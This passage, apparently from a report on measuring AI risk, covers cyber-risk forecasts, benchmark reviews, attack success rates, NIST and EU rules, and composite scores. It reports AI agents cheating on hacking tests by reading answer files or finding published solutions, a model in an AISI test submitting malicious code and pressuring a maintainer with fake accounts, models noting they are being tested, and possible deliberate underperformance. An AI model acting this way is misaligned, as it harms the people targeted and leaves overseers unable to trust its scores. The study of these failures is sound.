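For the full ransomware scenario, the researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts and nine accepted. Each expert gave the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the true value lay between them, and a best guess. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop led by skilled forecasters and made all their estimates again. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert gave 50 such sets of numbers per round.

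The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the cost of an attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks got harder. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of criminals has no fixed upper limit.

At the workshop, experts discussed the reasoning behind the estimates. Some thought AI would bring in few new gangs because the main barrier is joining a criminal network. For example, LockBit, which rented out its ransomware, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old ransomware code, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. The experts also disagreed on whether a model that is good at hacking would be good at negotiating a ransom.

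The width of an expert's range did not reliably show how far their best guess was from the group's, although an expert with an unusual guess has a reason to give a wide range. The correlation between width and distance, calculated for each expert, ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

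### How far the totals spread

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five security specialists and used its estimates. On the ransomware scenario, where they had both human and model estimates, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

Multiplying the estimates makes such gaps much larger. If one forecaster's figures for groups, attempts and damage are each 70% below another's, the total is 97% lower. In the paper, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in places more than ten times the model's. The human distribution was also so skewed that more than three-quarters of the simulated values fell below the mean, which a minority of very high values pulled up.

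Estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers had the best AI of late 2025. It fell for ransomware against large companies and for espionage by top state agencies. The rationale generated by the model simulating the specialists was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but part of the fall comes from the formula used to average each range, which is the same as in the hiring example. A baseline with a minimum of 1 attack, a most likely value of 2 and a maximum of 15 averages 4. If AI raises the most likely value to 2.5 but the forecaster gives a narrow range of 1.5 to 3.5, the average drops to 2.5.

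The biggest increase was for phishing (tricking people with fake emails) by amateurs. Neither benchmark tests the ability to write such emails, so the estimate rests on an assumption by the model playing the specialists that a good hacker could also write them.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the results can help with comparisons, such as which attacks to defend against first, and that publishing numbers lets other experts say exactly where they disagree.

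### Objections and the researchers' replies

A benchmark stops being useful once models solve all of it, because every stronger model then gets the same estimate. The method therefore allows only benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum. Benchmarks may not meet this condition for long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 20% on Cybench in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored more than twice that later the same year. Each replacement benchmark requires new estimates, which take experts weeks or months. The researchers hope that language models will eventually make most of the estimates, which would be faster, but the tenfold gap on ransomware shows how much the estimates could change.

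Another objection is that the link from score to harm is entirely opinion. The researchers reply that no data connect a benchmark score to, say, the number of ransomware gangs, and that the nuclear industry also relies on experts where it has few records. In one check, they sent a reviewer twelve baseline probabilities with reasons for each, after secretly falsifying three of the probabilities and their reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging for the baseline, although the check involved only one reviewer. It is also easier to spot a wrong figure about present-day crime than to predict what criminals would do with a model that doesn't exist yet.

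Even the baseline has large gaps, because criminals publish little, and mostly about attacks that worked, while victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation. In the model, the number of attackers also doesn't depend on their chance of success, though easier attacks would presumably attract more people. Murray and colleagues describe this as a simplification that later versions could remove.

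Two assumptions raise the risk model's estimates. It assumes that companies do not improve their defences in response to AI, because the researchers expect attackers to adopt AI faster. It also assumes that criminals have full use of the AI model's skills, because determined users can still get around the safeguards of leading models. Someone who disagrees with the second assumption can multiply the estimates by the probability that attackers get full access. If that probability were 50% for each group in the table above, and attackers without access worked as before, the extra loss would be about half as large.

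Other omissions push the estimates down. The experts described their uncertainty about average damage, so the simulation largely misses rare attacks that cost far more than usual. The researchers recommend modelling those attacks separately. The researchers also assume that test scores show everything a model can do. If testers fail to draw out its full ability, or if the model deliberately underperforms, the risk estimate will be too low in every scenario that uses the score.

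The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can yet check the results. A clinic can follow up its patients and count the cancers that Model A missed, but no comparable record exists of losses caused by AI. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong. They propose publishing predictions before uplift studies report, and comparing estimates with data from firms that track cyberattacks. One of their models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per gang once AI can solve all of BountyBench, large enough for those firms to notice. If no rise appeared, that would count against the model, but a rise might have causes other than AI, since AI models and criminal methods both change quickly.

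Murray and colleagues describe how Rodriguez and colleagues used more than 12,000 real incidents to find the steps that take up at least a tenth of an attack's resources, then measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps need. In biology, Luca Righetti started from a hypothetical result in which AI enables an extra 10% of science undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and estimated how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become. Both methods still need someone to judge how many people would attempt an attack.

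### A review of 210 safety benchmarks

Most safety benchmarks include none of these steps. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recorded what each measures and how it scores the results.

| What the benchmark does | Number of benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only for known, predefined risks | 170 | 81% |
| Uses a pass/fail proportion as its main or only score | 166 | 79% |
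| Relies on isolated, single-turn exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| Ties its definitions to an established framework, rule or standard | 79 | 38% |
| Distinguishes between levels of severity | 36 | 17% |

Only 14 of the 36 benchmarks that grade severity gave a principled reason for their grades. The review's detailed findings show that 79% of benchmarks rely on pass/fail proportions, and cite two that call those proportions probabilities. This is a narrower claim than the one in the review's introduction, which describes all of the 79% as treating test frequencies as calibrated probabilities. A benchmark can report that a model failed 3% of its prompts without implying anything about real users, although readers may still apply the figure to them.

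Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each type of request by how often people make that type of request. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a collection of real conversations, requests involving hate or toxicity were nearly three times as common as those about self-harm. By this estimate, the model would comply with about 1 self-harm request and 7 hateful or toxic ones in every 100,000 queries.

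They also convert one failure rate into money. In a benchmark called HarmBench, GPT-4 Turbo reproduced copyrighted material in 0.6% of tests. For a medium-sized service, the calculation is:

| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Failure rate in the benchmark | 0.6% |
| Share of queries that try to get around safeguards | 1% |
| Chance that a failure leads to legal action | 0.2% |
| Queries per year | 3.6 million |
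| Average damages | $31,591 |
| Expected yearly liability | about $14,000 |

Only the first row comes from the benchmark. The second counts every attempt to get around safeguards as an attempt to obtain copyrighted text. If only one in ten were an attempt to obtain such text, the liability would be about $1,400. If damages were about $2.9 million, the high end of past awards, the liability would be over $1 million. Yu and colleagues offer their result as an order-of-magnitude illustration, and it works well as one because readers can see which factor to question.

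A model's estimated harm can depend more on how many people use it than on its score. The researchers also tested how models respond to simulated American teenagers in mental-health crises. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below a "good" standard in 12.5% of responses. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. These estimates measure exposure to poor responses, not whether anyone was harmed. A language model graded the responses, and its grades exactly matched an expert's on 77% of 30 sampled items.

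### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Developers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed in making a model break its rules. Readers then compare rates from different publications for two models or two kinds of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues argued in 2025 that such comparisons are often invalid because the tests measure different things under the same name.

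An attack's reported success rate depends partly on how many times the tester tries it. If an attack works 5% of the time, a tester who tries it once per request will report a success rate of about 5%. A tester who tries it 50 times per request and counts any success will report about 92% for the same model and attack.

The reported rate of harmful answers also depends on the judge, usually another AI model, that decides whether each answer is harmful. If the true rate is 2%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, the reported rate will be 11.6%. A judge that flags fewer answers could report 2% for a model that is no safer.

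The requests also differ between tests. One test may consist mostly of requests for insults and another mostly of requests for instructions to build weapons, and a single average success rate doesn't show the mix. HarmBench, for example, reports one success rate across many kinds of harm. Two rates are comparable only if the testers used the same requests, number of tries, judge, model settings and safeguards. Even then, the rate is not the chance that a real attack will succeed, since real attackers choose their methods and keep the ones that work.

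### Conduct and capability in two 2026 cases

Some safety tests ask a model what it would do, or whether an action would be wrong. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, suggests that the answers can be poor predictors of what a model does. In July 2026, during one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against hacking. It says no harm resulted.

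The institute then replayed the scenario many times, as described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers asked the model about attacking separately, its answers often described it as harmful, so it would have scored well on a benchmark made up of such questions. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested, so their attack rate may be higher in ordinary use than in the replay.

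The other case is Anthropic's assessment of its models, which concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning harm from models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that claim in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

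The argument that a model poses little risk because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as models improve. If the next model scores higher on tests of hacking or long independent tasks, Anthropic will need better evidence about how it behaves to support the same conclusion.

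## What the NIST framework and other rules ask of metrics

A company that has tested an AI system still has to decide whether the system is safe enough to use. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, released in January 2023, is the best-known US guidance on that decision. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, describes it as voluntary. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is law. Both call for organisations to measure performance and manage risk, but neither contains a formula for converting a score into a level of risk.

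### The four functions

NIST divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: write policies and decide who is responsible for what
- Map: describe what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong
- Measure: test the system and monitor it in use
- Manage: decide whether to go ahead, and which risks to deal with first

Each function has a list of numbered outcomes, which NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* sets out in full. Everything one needs to calculate expected harm is somewhere in the lists, but the pieces are scattered. For the cancer screening clinic, they would be:

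| Item | What the organisation should do | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| MAP 1.5 | Decide how much risk it will tolerate | At most 2,500 units of harm per 10,000 people, say |
| MAP 3.2 | Examine the costs of errors, including costs other than money | One miss is as bad as 100 false alarms |
| MAP 5.1 | Document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact | Late diagnoses, needless follow-up examinations |
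| MEASURE 2.3 | Measure performance in conditions like those of use | Model A: 20 misses and 180 false alarms |
| MEASURE 2.6 | Show that the remaining risk is within the tolerance | 2,180 is less than 2,500 |
| MANAGE 1.1 | Decide whether to deploy the system | Yes |

The clinic had to supply the arithmetic to get from the fourth row to the fifth. NIST also accepts qualitative methods, so a clinic that wrote "risk: medium, tolerance: medium" could claim to have followed the framework too. MANAGE 1.4 defines residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks, but adding risks requires a common unit, and the framework doesn't provide one.

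### The MEASURE items on metrics

Under MEASURE 1.1, one of 22 items in the Measure function, organisations should choose metrics for the most significant risks first and document any risks they will not or cannot measure. Many developers instead start from existing benchmarks. Under MEASURE 1.2 and 2.13, organisations should also check regularly whether their metrics are still suitable and whether their testing works.

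Under the NIST framework, organisations should document the test sets, metrics and tools they use (2.1), ensure that any human subjects represent the relevant population (2.2), and show that the system is valid and reliable, noting where the results may not generalise (2.5). They should also evaluate fairness and bias (2.11).

The remaining items concern what happens after release. Organisations should monitor the system in use (2.4), look for unanticipated risks (3.1), and consider how to track risks that have no metric yet (3.2). Users and affected communities should be able to report problems, and organisations should incorporate those reports into their metrics (3.3). Under items 4.1 to 4.3, organisations should connect their measurements to the setting where people use the system, with help from experts and field data.

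NIST also publishes a "playbook" of suggested actions for each item. The chapter on this function, NIST's *Measure*, is more specific than the framework. It recommends that organisations:

- define acceptable limits for performance, such as how errors are distributed
- record which metrics they considered but did not use
- report uncertainty, for example with confidence intervals
- check that a metric measures the concept it claims to measure
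- document how the test conditions differ from those of use
- attack the system deliberately to find gaps between its claimed and actual performance

The second suggestion would make selective reporting harder. Models can rank differently on different measures, so a developer who tries ten measures and publishes one can often choose which model ranks first.

The playbook also recommends looking beyond averages across test cases to "pockets of failures" that could be costly. NIST warns that tests on fixed datasets don't measure a system's effects in actual use. They support only a forecast of those effects, which rests on assumptions about how people will use the system.

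Most of these suggestions are sensible, and a team that followed them would avoid many of the mistakes described so far. But a team can meet well over half of the 22 items at least partly by writing a document, even if its system performs badly. Only MEASURE 2.6 requires risk to stay within a limit, and the organisation chooses that limit itself.

### What should accompany an accuracy figure

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the framework's chapter on trustworthy AI, has the most direct advice on accuracy. It says organisations should always pair an accuracy measurement with details of the test method and a clearly defined, realistic test set that represents the expected conditions of use. They should also consider false positive and false negative rates, how people and the system perform together, and whether the results hold outside the training conditions.

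NIST makes separate results for different parts of the data optional, writing only that accuracy measurements "may include" them. This wording is weak, given how much error rates differed between groups in the police facial recognition test. The playbook goes further and suggests breaking results down by race, age, gender, ethnicity, ability and region.

NIST takes its definition of accuracy from an ISO document, which defines it as how close a result is to the true value. This is broader than the share of cases a system gets right, because it also covers a model's estimate of a tumour's size in millimetres. A supplier can therefore follow NIST's wording and report an "accuracy" that isn't calculated from a confusion matrix.

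NIST says that some types of failure can cause more harm than others and that measurements should take this into account. It leaves the choice of metrics and their exact thresholds to human judgement.

### Why NIST thinks AI risk is hard to measure

NIST lists several problems with risk metrics, most of which have appeared in earlier examples:

- A metric can be oversimplified. By accuracy, a rule that never flags anyone ties with Model B.
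- People can game it. A developer can train a model on questions that resemble a public benchmark, which raises the score more than it improves the model.
- People can come to rely on it in unexpected ways, as when a benchmark made for comparing research models ends up in a purchasing contract.
- It can miss differences between groups and settings. Overall accuracy can rise while a smaller group's error rate doubles.
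- It can reflect the institution that developed it. Epic counted sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals keep for other reasons.

The organisation that develops a system may measure risk differently from the one that uses it, and may not disclose its method. A hospital that buys a model could then receive a risk rating without knowing which harms the developer counted.

NIST has since started a programme, AITE, to counter the gaming of test scores. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that AITE tests models on data they have not seen before, beginning with large models that process both images and text. This makes it much harder to raise a score by memorising answers, but it doesn't make the questions more like real use or show how much harm a wrong answer would do.

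### No set level of acceptable risk

NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, which is how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its goals. It says that acceptable risk depends heavily on the context and the application, and changes over time as policies and norms do. Organisations should follow their sector's rules where these exist, and otherwise "define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves.

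In one partial exception, NIST says that if a system presents unacceptable risk, for example because severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk. But the framework has no test for when a catastrophic risk is "present".

Some sector regulators are starting to be more specific. The OCC, which regulates US national banks, gives its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI in areas such as lending, payments and fraud detection (OCC, 2026). It includes an example method for sorting systems into risk tiers, and separate components for testing and performance monitoring.

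NIST's guidance for whole organisations also comes closer to putting numbers on risk. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), a draft on technology risk is meant to help organisations quantify risk scenarios in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other business risks. The draft covers AI, cybersecurity, privacy and other technology risks. An accuracy score would be only one input to such a scenario.

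### Draft guidance on benchmarks

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. Like the framework, it is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides its practices into three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST says such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective, but considers them particularly useful for organisations short of time, expertise or money.

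The order of the stages matters because an evaluator who first writes down the question, such as "will this model give dangerous advice to patients?", may find that no existing benchmark measures this. Later practices cover finding bugs in the test, estimating uncertainty, sharing results for individual questions and qualifying the claims in the final report. The draft separates variation between runs from variation between questions, a distinction that Keller and colleagues develop in detail in a companion report.

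The Princeton researchers who study the reliability of agents sent comments in March 2026. Princeton University's group praised the draft's structure but called accuracy "necessary but insufficient" as an objective, because it doesn't show whether an agent's failures are repeatable, predictable or severe. They asked NIST to treat reliability as an objective in its own right, and made several specific requests:

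- Evaluators should run each task several times and report how much the results vary. The draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.
- They should ask agents how confident they are and compare the answers with the results, which the draft does not mention.
- They should report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as the average. The draft already notes that high-stakes assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behaviour.
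- Any claim about an agent should specify whether a person will check its work.

The last request can change what a score means more than a large improvement in the model would. Suppose an agent gets 90% of 1,000 tasks right. If it works alone, all 100 errors take effect. If a person checks every result and catches 95% of the errors, only 5 take effect. The researchers give 90% as an example of accuracy that may be good enough to assist people but not to replace them.

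They also suggest borrowing from aviation, where a system must meet a reliability target that depends on how serious its failure would be. This is the closest their comments come to connecting a score with a level of risk. As in aviation, though, no practical test could confirm that a system meets the strictest targets.

In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights organisations welcomed NIST's effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible and asked the agency to expand it. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, links to the draft and gives practical advice on automated benchmark evaluations, including how to write the code and find bugs in it.

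### The ARIA pilot and its index

Benchmarks leave out the people who use a system, so in 2024 NIST launched a programme called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) to include them. Its pilot tested applications built on language models in three scenarios: discussing television programmes without spoiling the plot, planning meals for people with particular dietary needs, and giving travel directions and recommendations.

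The pilot tested each application at three levels. In model testing, evaluators checked whether the application could do what its developer claimed. In red teaming, testers tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it much as they normally would. Annotators then labelled the conversations, and the testers answered questions about their experience.

NIST combines this evidence in the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx, which is structured as a tree. The lowest level holds the evidence, such as annotators' labels and testers' answers. Each higher point summarises those directly below it, using a rule the evaluators choose, such as an average. The top holds a single score, but anyone can trace it back down the branches to the evidence.

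Here is a simplified, invented tree for a meal-planning chatbot, with risk scored from 0 (none) to 10 (highest):

| Level of testing | Annotators' score | Testers' score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red teaming | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Field testing | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Whole tree | | | 4 |

The branches show that the chatbot works well until someone attacks it, and that ordinary users noticed problems the annotators did not. A reader who saw only the 4 might instead conclude that the chatbot is moderately risky in general. If the evaluators took the highest score at the top instead of the average, the chatbot would get an 8 from the same evidence.

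The index therefore keeps information that accuracy discards, and it includes human experience, which benchmarks usually leave out. But the evaluators' choice of rule can matter as much as the evidence, as it did with NOHARM's severity weights. A score of 4 also has no unit of harm, so nobody can multiply it by a number of users to find how many people with a nut allergy will receive a dangerous recipe.

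### The newest NIST drafts

In August 2026, NIST released another draft, the TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for building assessments around an organisation's own objectives instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. The public comment period closed on 6 October.

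Customised tests should be more relevant to harm in a particular setting, but their results are harder to compare. If two hospitals design different assessments, a buyer can't tell from the results which hospital's model is better. NIST has separately been preparing a more general standard on AI testing, intended to fit with existing and future international standards.

The framework is also changing. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a note now at the top of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023). On 9 December 2026, NIST released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment.

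### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as hiring tools, credit assessment tools and medical devices. The Act defines risk much as NIST does. It covers risk in Article 9 and accuracy in Article 15.

Under Article 9, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures to reduce them. It must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose. Setting the threshold in advance prevents a provider from deciding what is good enough after seeing the result.

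The Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, but it doesn't specify a number or how to derive one from the test results. Providers assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses, such as hiring, while an outside body checks it for riskier medical devices.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the instructions for use, providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics they used. Under Article 13, those instructions must also describe circumstances that could affect performance and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.

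These duties would help the buyer of a skin cancer app, because a maker that declared 99.8% accuracy would also have to describe the conditions under which that figure might not hold. But the Act doesn't specify which metric to declare, so the maker could still choose accuracy over recall unless a standard prevented it or the body checking the device objected.

As adopted in 2024, the Act set these requirements to take effect on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The Act's current text will show which dates apply.

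One reason for the proposed delay was that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for writing the technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the Commission has officially recognised, is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. Such a standard could specify how to measure accuracy, which the Act leaves open.

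General-purpose models come under separate rules. Providers of the most capable ones must evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with serious cyberattacks. Providers that follow a voluntary code of practice from 2025 define risk tiers by what a model can do and decide in advance how they will respond when a model reaches one. The code links test results to decisions more firmly than Article 15 does. But a capability tier is not an estimate of harm, and the companies write their own tiers.

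### Two ISO standards

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC cover scores and risk in separate documents. ISO/IEC TS 4213, published in 2022, describes how to measure and report the performance of classifiers, including scores such as accuracy, precision, recall and F1. Two laboratories that follow it should calculate their scores in compatible ways, so differences between the scores are more likely to come from the models.

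ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing AI risk. It adapts the general process of ISO 31000, in which an organisation identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats its risks using criteria it sets itself. An organisation could apply both documents correctly and still have no rule for using the results of the first in the second.

### Who should decide what is acceptable

Critics of these frameworks object that they leave the hardest judgement to the organisation that gains most from a favourable answer. A company that sells a cancer screening model keeps the revenue, while patients bear most of the harm from a missed cancer. NIST partly addresses this in MEASURE 1.3, which calls for assessors who did not develop the system and for consultation with users and affected communities. But it calls for that consultation only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company that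 tolerates more risk can consult fewer people.

NIST's defence is that acceptable risk really does depend on context. Suppose one clinic screens for a dangerous cancer and another for a mild skin condition, with the same two models and the same error counts:

| | Dangerous cancer | Mild skin condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | 100 | 2 |
| Highest harm the clinic accepts | 2,500 | 200 |
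| Harm with Model A | 2,180 (accept) | 220 (reject) |
| Harm with Model B | 5,050 (reject) | 150 (accept) |

Each clinic accepts the model that the other rejects, and both can be right. Any single accuracy threshold would lead to the wrong choice for at least one of them. Under a rule requiring 98.5% accuracy, for example, both clinics would end up with Model B.

But this defence only shows that the limit should vary with the use, not that each organisation should choose its own. If both clinics screened similar patients for the same cancer but set different limits, patients at one would face more danger for no medical reason. A regulator could set one limit for that cancer and another for the skin condition.

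Having a regulator set the limit works best where it already knows the field and has good records of harm. This is much harder for a general-purpose chatbot, which may give medical advice, write software and help with homework, because the regulator would need a limit for each use and many of the uses would be new. Leaving the choice to the developer is then easier to defend, if the developer publishes its limit and reasons so that others can object.

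### What is missing from "98% accurate"

Model A's developer could truthfully advertise it as "98% accurate". The MEASURE items show how much a buyer would still need to ask for:

| Item | Missing from the claim | What the developer or clinic could add |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Which risks came first, and which nobody measured | Missed cancers came first; nobody tested the model on new scanners |
| 2.1 | The test set, the metrics and the threshold | 10,000 people, 1% of them sick, at one threshold |
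| 2.2 | Whether the people tested resemble the patients | A comparison of age, symptoms and other characteristics |
| 2.3 | How often each kind of error occurs | Misses 20% of sick people; flags 1.8% of healthy people |
| 2.4, 3.1 | Performance since release | Regular checks against later diagnoses |
| 2.5 | Uncertainty, and where the result may not hold | Accuracy 97.7% to 98.3%; recall 71% to 87%; precision falls if the disease is rarer |
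| 2.6 | How the remaining risk compares with a limit | 2,180 units of harm, if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms |
| 2.11 | Results for different groups | Both error rates by age, sex and skin colour |
| 4.1–4.3 | What happens after the model gives its answer | Whether a doctor also reads the scans that the model clears |

A baseline is also missing. NIST's *Manage* function advises organisations to weigh a system's risks against its benefits before deciding whether it is the right solution. For Model A, the answer depends on what the clinic would do without it.

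The developer could report much of this in a few sentences: "In a test on 10,000 people, 100 of whom had cancer, the model found 80 of the cancers and missed 20. It also flagged 180 healthy people. We have not tested it on people with symptoms or with other scanners." A doctor could use this to estimate harm.

The clinic would still need its own figures for severity and the number of patients to make the estimate, and it would then have to choose a limit. Model A passes if the limit is 2,500 units of harm per 10,000 people and fails if it is 2,000, and the framework gives no reason to prefer either limit.

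## Arguments for and against reporting one number

The clinic could compare Model A with its limit because expected harm is a single number. The case for single numbers is stronger than it may look, though critics of AI testing often advise against them.

### Why people want one number

Someone choosing between systems needs a way to rank them. A clinic can study twenty measures of three models, but it will buy only one, and its choice implies a view of how much each measure matters. A published formula for combining the measures into one score lets other people see how much weight each measure gets.

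People who choose without a formula can also go round in circles. Suppose a buyer prefers whichever system wins on most measures, and three systems rank as follows:

| | Accuracy | Fairness | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| System U | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| System V | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| System W | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Suppose a buyer compares three systems, U, V and W, on accuracy, fairness and security. U beats V on accuracy and fairness, V beats W on accuracy and security, and W beats U on fairness and security. Whichever system the buyer picks, another beats it on two of the three measures. Ranking the systems by a single score cannot produce this kind of cycle.

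A shared score lets people compare systems without being experts. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, note that overall scores are popular for students, consumer products and energy efficiency. They add that regulators and companies both want rules precise enough to check, such as the US limits on how much electricity a refrigerator may use.

A long list of measures also lets a developer report only the flattering ones. Piorkowski and colleagues count more than 70 measures of fairness alone. Suppose two systems are equally fair, and each of 70 measures has a 5% chance of favouring the developer's system by luck. If the measures were independent, the developer would have a 97% chance of finding at least one that did. Real fairness measures overlap, which lowers the chance. If everyone agrees on a single score before the test, the developer can't choose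 among measures afterwards.

The single number in these arguments does not have to be accuracy. Expected harm also gives a single ranking, and a doctor can dispute its weights because they describe harm to patients. Weights are harder to defend in a composite score that adds measures with no common unit.

### Weights and offsetting

Suppose a hospital is choosing among three AI systems to sort patients' messages by urgency. It compares each system's accuracy, its highest error rate in any patient group, and its rate of severe failures, such as marking a message about a heart attack as routine. To combine the measures, the hospital converts each to points. A perfect result on a measure earns 100 points. Accuracy of 90%, an error rate of 20% in the worst-served group, or 20 severe failures per 10,000 messages earns 0 points.

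| | System P | System Q | System R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% (70 points) | 94% (40 points) | 92% (20 points) |
| Worst-group error | 14% (30 points) | 7% (65 points) | 10% (50 points) |
| Severe failures per 10,000 | 8 (60 points) | 6 (70 points) | 1 (95 points) |
| Score if accuracy counts half and the others a quarter each | **57.5** | 53.8 | 46.3 |
| Score with equal weights | 53.3 | **58.3** | 55.0 |
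| At most 2 severe failures per 10,000? | No | No | **Yes** |

P wins if accuracy counts half, and Q wins with equal weights. A hard limit of 2 severe failures leaves only R.

Like F1, each weighting implies how bad one kind of error is relative to another. With equal weights, one severe failure lowers a system's score as much as 50 ordinary errors. If accuracy makes up half the score, one severe failure lowers it as much as 25 ordinary errors. Neither ratio appears in the formula, and a doctor who saw them might reject both.

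Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on how each measure is scaled. If the hospital set the zero score at 10 severe failures instead of 20, R would rank first, with 53.3 against 48.3 for Q and 40 for P.

A weighted average also lets a good result offset a dangerous one. Suppose an update raises P's accuracy from 97% to 99% but also raises its severe failures from 8 to 12 per 10,000. If accuracy counts for half the score, P's score rises from 57.5 to 62.5, even though it now makes 50% more severe failures. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score to avoid this problem.

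The hospital could rank the systems by their lowest points instead of their average. A high score on one measure could then no longer offset a low score on another, but the ranking would still depend on the scales. Q would come first and R last, because an accuracy of 92% earns only 20 points.

A hard limit can also increase expected harm. Per 10,000 messages, R makes 7 fewer severe failures than P but 507 more ordinary errors. R therefore does more expected harm than P unless a severe failure is at least about 72 times as bad as an ordinary error. The limit makes sense if the hospital thinks severe failures are that bad, or if it cares about the worst outcomes for reasons that an average leaves out.

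### Scores as targets

Even a well-chosen score can stop being a good measure once people try to raise it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky argue that AI is especially prone to it because most AI methods work by optimising a metric. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on "a set of evals someone built". It adds that researchers have repeatedly found AI tests easy to game.

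AI agents can game a test without help from their developers. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 hacking tasks. The researchers checked each attempt individually. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test's files. Cheating inflated some models' results as much as fivefold.

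An earlier NIST audit found cheating in only 0.3% of records from the hacking benchmark Cybench. NIST uses "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the real setting the test imitates. It warned that its review could miss some of these cases.

When Kouremetis and colleagues told the models which behaviours were forbidden and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before.

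Cheating on this test makes a model look more dangerous, because the test measures hacking skill. If Murray and colleagues' risk model used the inflated scores, it would overestimate the losses from ransomware. On a test of safe behaviour, similar cheating would make a model look safer than it is.

Testers can count the cheats and correct the score, but they may miss some. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, argues that human inspection and AI judges can be unreliable. The benchmark's tasks therefore contain planted loopholes, so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count of those cheats more reliable, though an agent may also find loopholes that nobody planted. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor and treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds.

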